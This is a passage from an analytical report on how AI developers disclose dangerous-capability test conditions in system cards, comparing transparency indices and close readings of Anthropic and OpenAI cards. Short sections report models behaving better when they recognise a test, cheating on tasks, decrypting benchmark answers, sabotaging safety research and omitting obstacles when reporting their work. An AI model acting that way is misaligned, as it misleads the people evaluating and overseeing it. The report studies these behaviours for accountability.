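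| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None noted | None noted | None noted | F |

Meta's entry on attempts is arguably the fullest. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the company reported results for several values of *k* and allowed up to 100 answer submissions per challenge. The submission limit matters because a model that can keep submitting answers until one is accepted has an advantage over one that gets a single submission, even if both scores are labelled pass@1.

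Most of Google's entry, including the scaffolds, comes from the framework report for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, because the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to it. An auditor using STREAM, which covers one document at a time, would give no credit for those scaffolds. The institute's approach is fairer to a company that splits its reporting between documents, but it relies on Google having tested the newer model the same way as the older one.

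A list of techniques also isn't evidence that the elicitation worked. The institute lists Deep Think, which gives the model more computation, as part of Google's elicitation in every area of risk. But in its separate cybersecurity notes, it records that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse with Deep Think than without it. Google had tested both settings, and reporting both results is more useful than reporting only that the model had extra computation.

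The notes give examples rather than a complete list. OpenAI's elicitation entry, for instance, omits the three runs on CVE-Bench and the 16 trials on its cyber range, although the institute mentions both elsewhere in the same report. A missing detail in one of the longer entries is therefore weak evidence that the company withheld it. The evidence is stronger for the four companies for which the institute's staff looked for any account of elicitation and found none.

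This selectiveness makes it hard to detect change. In 2026, as in 2025, the institute records repeated attempts for OpenAI and none for Google. The models and tests differ, so this can't establish a trend, but these notes contain no sign that Google has started to report attempts on its dangerous capability evaluations.

The index shows which risks a company left out more clearly than STREAM does, because the institute checks every company against the same list. The institute found no tests of manipulation for GPT-5.5 and no tests of AI research ability for Grok 4.1. It also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index, although Anthropic had run two on the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6.

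Tasks that developers leave out of a test get less attention. The notes mention that Anthropic used only 35 Cybench challenges, OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40, and Google again omitted two RE-Bench tasks. But no indicator covers these omissions, so they appear only where the staff happened to include them.

The survey covers conditions that a card may not mention, particularly for outside tests. OpenAI and Meta reported giving at least some outside testers a helpful-only or base model with no filters. The most access Google reported giving was to a model with its safety filters off, which might still refuse some requests. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished only after the company had put the model into broad internal use.

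Nobody independently checks these answers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. One of its indicators is whether a company hired independent experts to verify its dangerous capability evaluations, and its staff found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies.

### How the evidence becomes a grade

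The panel has seven reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer read the evidence for their assigned domains and gave each company a letter grade in each one. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so a reviewer could treat elicitation as the most important part of risk assessment or ignore it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score. It published the averages and some of the reviewers' comments, but kept individual grades confidential.

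Elicitation would have little effect on the overall score even if reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally. It is one of six indicators in one of six domains, so it would count for 1/36 of the total. A company that rose from an F (0 points) to an A (4 points) on elicitation alone would gain 0.11 points overall. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 2.66 to 2.28, is more than three times that.

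The grades for risk assessment aren't a guide to which company described its tests better. Google got a C+ and Meta got a D+, even though Meta's elicitation entry includes numbers of attempts and helpful-only models and Google's includes neither. The reviewers had other evidence to consider, including Meta's lack of manipulation tests, and their grades may well be fair for the domain as a whole.

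The grades also mix how well a company tested its model with how well it reported the tests. The indicator is about how clearly the company explains its tests, but the reviewers, as summarised by the institute, also criticised xAI's testing itself for "weak elicitation". A company could therefore lower its grade by candidly describing a poor test, which would not happen with a completeness score.

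Small differences between grades deserve little weight. The institute names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that category. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the results table and a C+ in the paragraph above it, probably because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### One entry, checked by arithmetic

The institute's notes on Anthropic are inconsistent about attempts in the Cybench test of Claude Opus 4.7. In the cybersecurity notes, the institute describes the test as pass@10 but reports a pass@1 result of 96%. In the elicitation notes, it describes the test as pass@1 with ten trials per challenge.

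A 96% pass@1 score means the model succeeds in 96% of single attempts, whereas a 96% pass@10 score would require success in only about 28% of single attempts if every challenge were equally hard, since 1 − (1 − 0.28)^10 is roughly 0.96.

The institute's other numbers are strong evidence that the 96% score is pass@1. Anthropic used 35 challenges. With exactly ten trials on each, pass@10 counts a challenge as either solved or unsolved, so the score must be a whole number out of 35. Solving 33 would give 94.3% and solving 34 would give 97.1%, so no pass@10 score rounds to 96%. The pass@1 score is the average over all 350 trials, and 336 successes would give exactly 96%. Whoever wrote "pass@10" probably confused the number of trials behind the estimate with the *k* in pass@k.

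The mistake is easy to make, and it matters to anyone comparing Opus 4.7 with Muse Spark, because Meta reported Cybench at several values of *k*. Readers can catch it only because the institute published its notes. If the error had influenced a reviewer's grade, no outsider could have traced it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' scoring is much easier to follow. They give each company a 1 or a 0 on each of 100 indicators, which cover how it built the model, the model itself and how people use it. The 2025 edition examined each company's flagship model as of about May 2025, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Two team members independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. Two people scoring at random, with about the same share of 1s, would agree just over half the time, so the criteria seem reasonably clear.

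Seven indicators cover evaluation results or the means to reproduce them.

| What the company must disclose | Companies that did, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for reproducing those evaluations | 2 (AI21 Labs, IBM) |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
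| Code and prompts for reproducing those evaluations | 1 (IBM) |
| Measured effect of the safeguards added after initial training | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Code and prompts for reproducing that measurement | 0 |

Four of these, the three on reproducibility and the one on overlap, are about method. Eleven of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero on all four. This had little effect on their totals, because a company could withhold everything about its methods and still score 96 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, despite missing two of the four.

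To earn a point for reproducibility, a company has to release both code and prompts. The code would normally reveal the scaffold and the number of attempts, so a point is good evidence that outsiders can find out how the company ran the test. A zero is much less informative, because a company that described its scaffold, attempts and settings over several pages but didn't release the code would get the same mark as one that disclosed nothing.

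The strict standard is also a poor fit for dangerous capability evaluations, because few people would want Anthropic or OpenAI to publish the prompts for a weapons test to earn a point. STREAM suits such tests better, since it allows redaction and attestation.

Google isn't among the four companies with a point for risk evaluations, although it published the chemical and biological results for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Reed and colleagues examined. Timing may be the reason. The indicator requires a company to disclose results when it releases the model, so a company that publishes them later can score zero.

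Some zeros may also be mistakes. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report, so the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same search separately. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers had to check everything it found. They combined both sets of findings before scoring. But 13 is a lot of indicators for the team that designed them to miss something on, which suggests caution about any audit in which one person looked for each detail.

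### Why the yearly averages aren't comparable

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined and the progress made in 2024 has been lost. They may be right, but three changes between 2024 and 2025 would have moved the average even if every company had disclosed the same information in both years.

The largest change was to the indicators. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100, but the 2025 edition kept only nine of them unchanged. Another 36 are revised, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Many of the revised indicators are stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The requirement to release code and prompts is also new, because earlier editions had no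 clear standard for reproducibility.

The list of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time in 2025. xAI tied for last place that year with 14 points. The researchers also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched public documents, in 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, and in 2025 seven companies submitted reports while the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

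Comparing only the six companies in every edition (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) removes the second problem. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Those five lost about 11 points on average, compared with 17 for the whole index, so the change of companies probably explains part of the overall fall. It can't explain all of it, and the new questions could account for much of the rest.

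Rankings within a year are a little more reliable, since every company is scored on the same questions. Meta fell from first of the six companies in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66 over the same period. These shifts partly reflect which questions the researchers chose, and only four points depend on evaluation method, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a company now describes its tests better.

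Tracking a single fact over time avoids these problems. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025, which is a clear decline in disclosure regardless of how the indicators changed. The paper gives no similar example for test conditions, but an auditor could look for one by checking whether successive cards report the number of runs on the same benchmark.

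The 2024 edition offers good evidence that scoring companies can lead them to disclose more. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and then discussed the marks with them over several months. On average, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators. The new disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points.

Most of those disclosures concerned the people who prepared training data, the computation used for training and the rules for users, not how companies ran their tests. A scorecard that asked for the scaffold and the number of attempts might lead companies to disclose those too, but only if they took part. Participation fell by half in 2025, and one company that declined said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

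### Tests of deployed agents

A system card usually describes tests of a model in a scaffold that the developer chose. Customers may use the same model in a product with a different scaffold, and the card's results may not hold for that product. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents, including browsers that carry out tasks, chatbots that can use tools and software for automating office work. Most of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

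The researchers searched public information up to the end of 2025 and filled in 45 fields for each agent. Eight of the fields cover safety, including guardrails, internal evaluations and third-party testing. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) had no public information. This share was highest for office software (66%) and lowest for chatbots (44%). Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

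The researchers found no safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for Perplexity's Comet, a browser that can carry out a task without further input from the user. Perplexity had published research on defending against malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but not an account of how it had tested Comet. HubSpot disclosed that its Breeze agents had undergone security testing but did not give the method or the results.

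A filled field doesn't necessarily contain much detail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. In its full entry in the index, the field for internal safety evaluations contains only a pointer to a section on agentic misuse in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. The researchers' instructions excluded tests of the underlying model alone, so it is debatable how much this field reveals about the product.

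The same ambiguity affects the paper's count of agents with their own system card. The findings section lists four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but a later case study includes only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. On either count, at least 26 of the 30 products have no card that covers the agent itself.

None of the eight fields covers how many attempts an agent had, which tasks the testers left out, or whether the guardrails were on during a test. Such questions would be premature for most of these products, which have no published results. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments, so some fields may be blank because nobody pointed out an existing disclosure.

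An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance, with developers sharing plenty of information about what their agents could do and little about safety. That edition covered 67 agents, including some from academic groups, and only nine of its fields carried over unchanged. As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, readers can't tell from the two editions whether disclosure improved.

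## How do close readers find what a card leaves out?

Checklists and scorecards cover only the questions an auditor thought to ask, so they can miss a test that the developer dropped or a rule of its own that it stopped following. Close readers find such omissions by comparing the card with other sources, such as the developer's earlier cards, its stated plans, the benchmark's own records or the results of outside tests. In one case, they found that Anthropic had declared a biology test no longer valid for ruling out danger, then reported new results from it without repeating the warning. But close reading can't show how common omissions are, because readers choose which details to pursue.

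### Earlier cards

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, pointed out the biology case in June 2025. The test consists of four tasks from LAB-Bench. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated (models already scored too high for it to be informative) and no longer considered it "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic restated the threshold (human-level performance on all four tasks) and gave new scores, but didn't mention the earlier judgement in its account of the test.

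Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three tasks but fell well short on the fourth, interpreting figures, so it stayed below the threshold. Someone who read only the Claude 4 card could find that mildly reassuring, without knowing from the earlier card that Anthropic had already stopped relying on the test for a weaker model. Anthropic may have decided that the figure task still left room for improvement, but it didn't explain this in the Claude 4 card, although it described two other tests there as saturated. Anthropic still included the LAB-Bench tasks among the biology tests in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

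The two cards differ in other ways too.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Claude 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench tasks | Saturated, no longer valid for ruling out danger | Threshold restated without the earlier judgement |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Threshold is expert-level performance in every subdomain | Threshold is the average expert score, 22.1% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Sonnet 3.7 beat experts on 17 of 33 | Sonnet 3.7 beat experts on 18 of 33 |
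| RE-Bench tasks | In the list of autonomy tests | Not in either list of autonomy tests |

Not all of these changes made the newer models look safer. The new virology threshold is more cautious than the old one because it is easier to reach. The change in Sonnet 3.7's score from 17 to 18 is small, but it affects a comparison in the Claude 4 card, where Anthropic described Opus 4's score of 17 as slightly lower than those of earlier models. By the previous card's figure, Opus 4 had tied with Sonnet 3.7.

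The missing RE-Bench tasks matter more, because METR had got a much higher score on them than Anthropic had with the same model. Anthropic might have had a good reason to drop a test that it couldn't run in a comparable way. But readers who started with the Claude 4 card wouldn't know that the tasks had been dropped.

Readers can also compare versions of a single card. One day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic listed both changes in a changelog. If a developer edited a card without listing the changes, readers would need a saved copy to notice.

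### Stated plans

Stein-Perlman's other main example of dropped information is Anthropic's abandoned ten-attempt rule for AI research tasks. The Claude 4 card shows how much that rule could matter. Anthropic used 42 long problems from SWE-bench Verified and set the threshold at an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. Opus 4 fell below the threshold, solving an average of 16.6 problems, or about 40%.

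That average implies 166 successes in 420 attempts. Under the ten-attempt rule, a problem would count as solved if any of its ten attempts succeeded. The 166 successes could have come from as few as 17 problems, if Opus 4 solved the same ones nearly every time, or from all 42, if the successes were spread across the set. Opus 4 would have stayed at or below half only if all its successes came from 21 problems or fewer, which would mean solving those at least about eight times in ten on average. The scoring rule could therefore have determined the result, but readers can't tell without the results for each problem. Anthropic wrote the old rule for an earlier set of tasks, so this calculation doesn't show that Opus 4 would have crossed the original threshold.

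Stein-Perlman also wrote that Anthropic gave models only one attempt on AI research tasks, which is too sweeping for this card. In one METR task, the model has to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic set the threshold at success in 20% of trials, and Opus 4 crossed it with 15 successes in 46. On a task about making code run faster, Anthropic reported the best run. Anthropic had thus kept something close to the ten-attempt reasoning for only some tests.

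### The benchmark's own records

Benchmark developers usually publish the benchmark's size and how well humans did on it. Reed and colleagues used published human scores to redraw Google's chart of biology results. Readers can also check the number of tasks. Anthropic described its 42 SWE-bench problems as the "valid" ones that would take more than an hour, which suggests it judged others invalid, but it didn't say how many or why in its account of the test. A reader could find out how many are missing by counting the problems over an hour in the benchmark's published time estimates.

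Rival developers make such comparisons too. In November 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, which takes over when Anthropic's safeguards flag a request. OpenAI had an obvious motive to mention this. Readers can't calculate how much the nine tasks could have changed the score without knowing how many tasks the exam has.

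### Outside tests

Outside testers had already run into the fallback problem with Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the safeguards flagged a prompt in Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The software recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. Most evaluators used the API, Anthropic's interface for developers, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. They could then score the task as a failure or send it to Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the product as customers would encounter it, so two careful testers could publish different scores for the same model.

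The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July after a US export ban. An outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it put the scores with and without the stricter safeguards in one table and added a footnote explaining that cyber safeguards had lowered the model's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, even on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. This is a clear improvement in reporting, since readers no longer needed an outsider to rerun the test.

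An outside tester's own account can also help readers judge how a developer describes the testing. In its summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that METR's external testing was consistent with its own assessment. But METR (2026) explains that it relied primarily on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR complemented this with a few tests of its own, and had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version. The card includes METR's account, so Anthropic didn't hide any of this, but people who read only the summary would probably overestimate how independent the evidence was. Anyone who counts fewer than 212 benchmarks in the card will also know that Anthropic has scores the card leaves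 out.

### Strong results without an argument

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that their models weren't too dangerous without explaining how their results, which often looked strong, supported that conclusion. He treated omitted details as a side point.

OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3. It said the model was close to saturating the first, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI never explained why these results put o3 just below that threshold rather than above it. Google DeepMind gave scores from six multiple-choice tests and mentioned open-ended red-teaming, but didn't share what the red-teaming found.

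The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models didn't solve professional-level hacking challenges often enough to be dangerous. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough to be dangerous. For one group of tests, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 had generally outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have performed well, although Anthropic had ruled out dangerous cyber abilities.

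He also argued that the companies hid most of their elicitation, and that the visible parts often looked poor. His evidence includes METR's higher RE-Bench score, the rerun of Meta's cyber tests and DeepMind's recalculation. These cases don't establish his conclusion that models are substantially more capable overall than reported, because he picked a few striking cases from a much larger set of tests.

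Some of the gaps were deliberate. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said it considered certain thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too sensitive to publish, and that it shared the complete assessment with outside testing partners. It is reasonable to withhold numbers for that reason, but Anthropic could still have said which tests its decision depended on.

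None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to the analysis. In the comments on AI Lab Watch's post, one reader defended the high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a high score overstates how useful a model would be in practice. Stein-Perlman doubted that the results affected companies' decisions much. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards partly because of its test results, which is some evidence against his view.

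Parts of the complaint are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that inform each threshold decision and "additional informational assessments" under separate headings, so readers can see which tests counted. OpenAI also no longer argues that its models lack these abilities. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical" for cybersecurity, and relies on its safeguards to make the release acceptable.

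The question of what result would change a developer's mind now applies to the next threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its second biological threshold. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know which number would have reversed it.

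He also disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for automated AI research. To support his case, he cites an outside estimate that METR had just made, which found that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers the company's work as a whole, so it doesn't directly measure what Mythos 5.2 can do, but readers can compare it with Anthropic's judgement.

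### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Stein-Perlman mostly examined one card from each company. In mid-2026 the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. A team at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, led by Michael Riegler, assessed how transparent and verifiable the new card was but did not test the models.

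According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that aren't available through the public API. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Simula's summary doesn't name the benchmarks, so readers can't tell from it whether those results were central to Anthropic's safety argument.

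Even evaluators with access to a model can't always determine the extent of its abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR concluded that it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks.

Simula compared Anthropic's disclosures about contaminated training data with those in its earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed fewer details than before, but still more than either rival. An auditor who made only one of these comparisons would have missed either the decline or Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Anthropic also gave more information than the other two companies about how its models compared with competitors'.

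Developers may also disclose problems outside a card. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. The model got the answers during the test, so a statement about training data wouldn't cover this problem.

Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic led with a reassuring headline and reported safety regressions less prominently. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model was also worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in its input) and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documents.

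The card partly supports this charge. In its executive summary, Anthropic began the paragraph on harmful requests by saying that the models generally performed similarly to earlier ones, but acknowledged regressions on suicide and self-harm in the same paragraph. The launch post is a better example of the problem. There, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and didn't mention the institute's finding in its paragraph on alignment. Anthropic's description and the institute's finding can both be true, because an average over many behaviours can stay flat while one gets much worse. "Seven times" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Simula's summary doesn't give. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter less than one from 5% to 35%.

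Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic had disclosed in the original card that the safeguard would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, and that it "will not be visible to the user". Outside testers would have been unable to tell whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from the safeguard. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model instead. Simula's summary doesn't mention the change, so a reader who checks its criticism against the current card will find a different safeguard.

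Developers have since reported some bad news more prominently. Anthropic said in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI said in the opening overview of the GPT-6.2 card that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a generally critical review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak regression plainly.

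### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Another model assigned the scores after an investigator had examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity.

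*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), argues that readers still can't tell how often the model recognised a test. If the model noticed a test but didn't act on it, the transcript would score 5 or less, in the same range as transcripts with only weak evidence of awareness. cheema also found little or no estimate of how awareness had changed the model's behaviour. If awareness made the model behave better, the audit would overstate how safe the model is in ordinary use.

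In an outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested can now make a model look much better behaved. But peralice used one environment, chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work and called the findings tentative. The line is also much more obvious than most clues in a realistic test, so these numbers can't be used to correct Anthropic's audit.

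### Claims that are too vague to check

Comparisons work best when a developer has said something precise enough to contradict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks might only mean that training has taught the model to do well on them.

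Cotra thinks the field needs more published evidence before it can make much use of auditors who verify safety claims. Outside investigators should share as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Companies would benefit too. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read competitors' system cards for practical methods but find too little detail to learn as much as they could. Cotra acknowledges that full disclosure isn't realistic. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

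Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the best counterexample. Its misalignment section makes eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This structure lets a critic say exactly which step of the argument they reject. But the headings use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "low", and it is hard to think of a single test result that would disprove the claims. A claim that Opus 4 solves fewer than half of 42 named problems, averaged over ten runs, is much narrower, and another tester could quickly refute it if it were false.

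Cotra's argument applies less well to biological and cyber tests, where developers publish thresholds and scores. The obstacle to checking those results is more often an unreported test condition than a claim too vague to test.

### Chosen examples

Stein-Perlman called his examples of bad elicitation "cherry-picked" and thought there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. The other close readings have the same weakness. A reader who searches hundreds of pages for problems will probably find some, and has little reason to write about the passages that held up. The published examples therefore don't show how many omissions a card has in total.

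Close readers also find more problems at companies that publish more. Most of the cases above concern Anthropic, which publishes long cards, changelogs, risk reports and written plans that readers can compare. The Future of Life Institute found no account of elicitation for four companies, and readers can't detect changes to methods that a developer has never described. The number of problems found is therefore a poor basis for ranking developers.

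Readers could reduce the first problem by deciding what to compare before they start. For instance, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card lists ten biology and autonomy tests, and all but RE-Bench reappear in the Claude 4 card. Checking every test on the list, including its threshold and its rule for counting attempts, would take longer than looking for a striking contradiction, but it would produce a rate that others could compare across developers and over time.

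## Have longer system cards become more complete?

System cards cover many more subjects than they did in 2024, but there is little evidence that developers describe each test more completely. Anthropic's cards for its leading models grew from 120 pages in May 2025 to 319 in June 2026, while the part on chemical and biological tests stayed at about 16 pages. The next version's card, from September 2026, was a third shorter. Nobody appears to have graded any 2026 card against STREAM, so the evidence on completeness is indirect.

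### How long the cards are

The largest count comes from *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), in the newsletter Free Systems. It covers 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, and the average system card is about 30,700 words long. At 250 words a minute, the average system card would take about two hours to read, and the whole collection nearly 32.

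The average of 30,700 words can't cover all 22 documents, because their total of 476,000 words works out to only about 21,600 each. At most 15 documents of that average length would fit within the total, so the average must leave out at least seven. Campsie and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have averaged only the documents that developers call system cards and excluded the shorter ones called model cards. The 30,700 figure is therefore best read as the length of a typical long card.

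Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the project's website, which puts it below the average. The website now covers 28 models, 24 of them from 2026, so it shows recent practice but is a poor guide to how much cards have grown since 2024.

Page counts give a better idea of the trend, at least for Anthropic.

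| Developer and model | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 6 pages of assessment |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Just over 40 pages |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | No formal card |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | May 2025 | 120 pages |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 245 pages |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 pages |
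| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 pages |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | More than 140 pages |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | About 210 pages |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 28,000 words |

*How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (Workroom Productions, 2026) gives the six-page figure for Claude 3.5, and the count for Opus 4.7 comes from a blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. The Claude 3.5 document is a misleading starting point because Anthropic wrote it as an addendum to its fuller Claude 3 card. A fairer comparison starts in early 2025. When Anthropic's Claude 4 card came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

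The 319-page figure comes from Mowshowitz's 2026 review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. It is consistent with the card's table of contents, whose last entry starts on page 316. For Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1, the figures are the pages on which the last entries start, so those cards could be slightly longer.

A card's length also depends on the type of model. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card came out three weeks after its Fable 5 card and was less than half as long. The company considered Sonnet 5 less capable than its leading models, so it had less reason to investigate new dangers. A chart of the lengths of all Anthropic's cards would show a sharp drop in June 2026 that had little to do with any change in reporting policy.

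Averages also leave out models that have no card. The software vendor Ask Sage keeps an index of official documents, *Canonical Provider Documentation*, which lists only a launch post for GPT-4.1 mini and nano. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. Readers probably gain more when a thin document becomes an extensive one than when a document grows from 232 pages to 319.

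Some short documents depend on longer ones. OpenAI wrote in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, that its safety approach was largely the same as in two earlier cards, so readers need all three for the full account. Anthropic also publishes material outside its cards. Its August 2026 Risk Report, published a month before the shorter Fable 5.1 card, devoted more than 65 pages to misalignment alone.

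### What fills the pages

The tables of contents in three Anthropic system cards show which sections grew and which shrank. Each figure below is the number of pages from the start of one section to the start of the next, so it could be off by a page.

| Subject | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks other than cyber | 31 | 42 | 31 |
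| Cyber | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, bias and misuse of agents | 17 | 29 | 31 |
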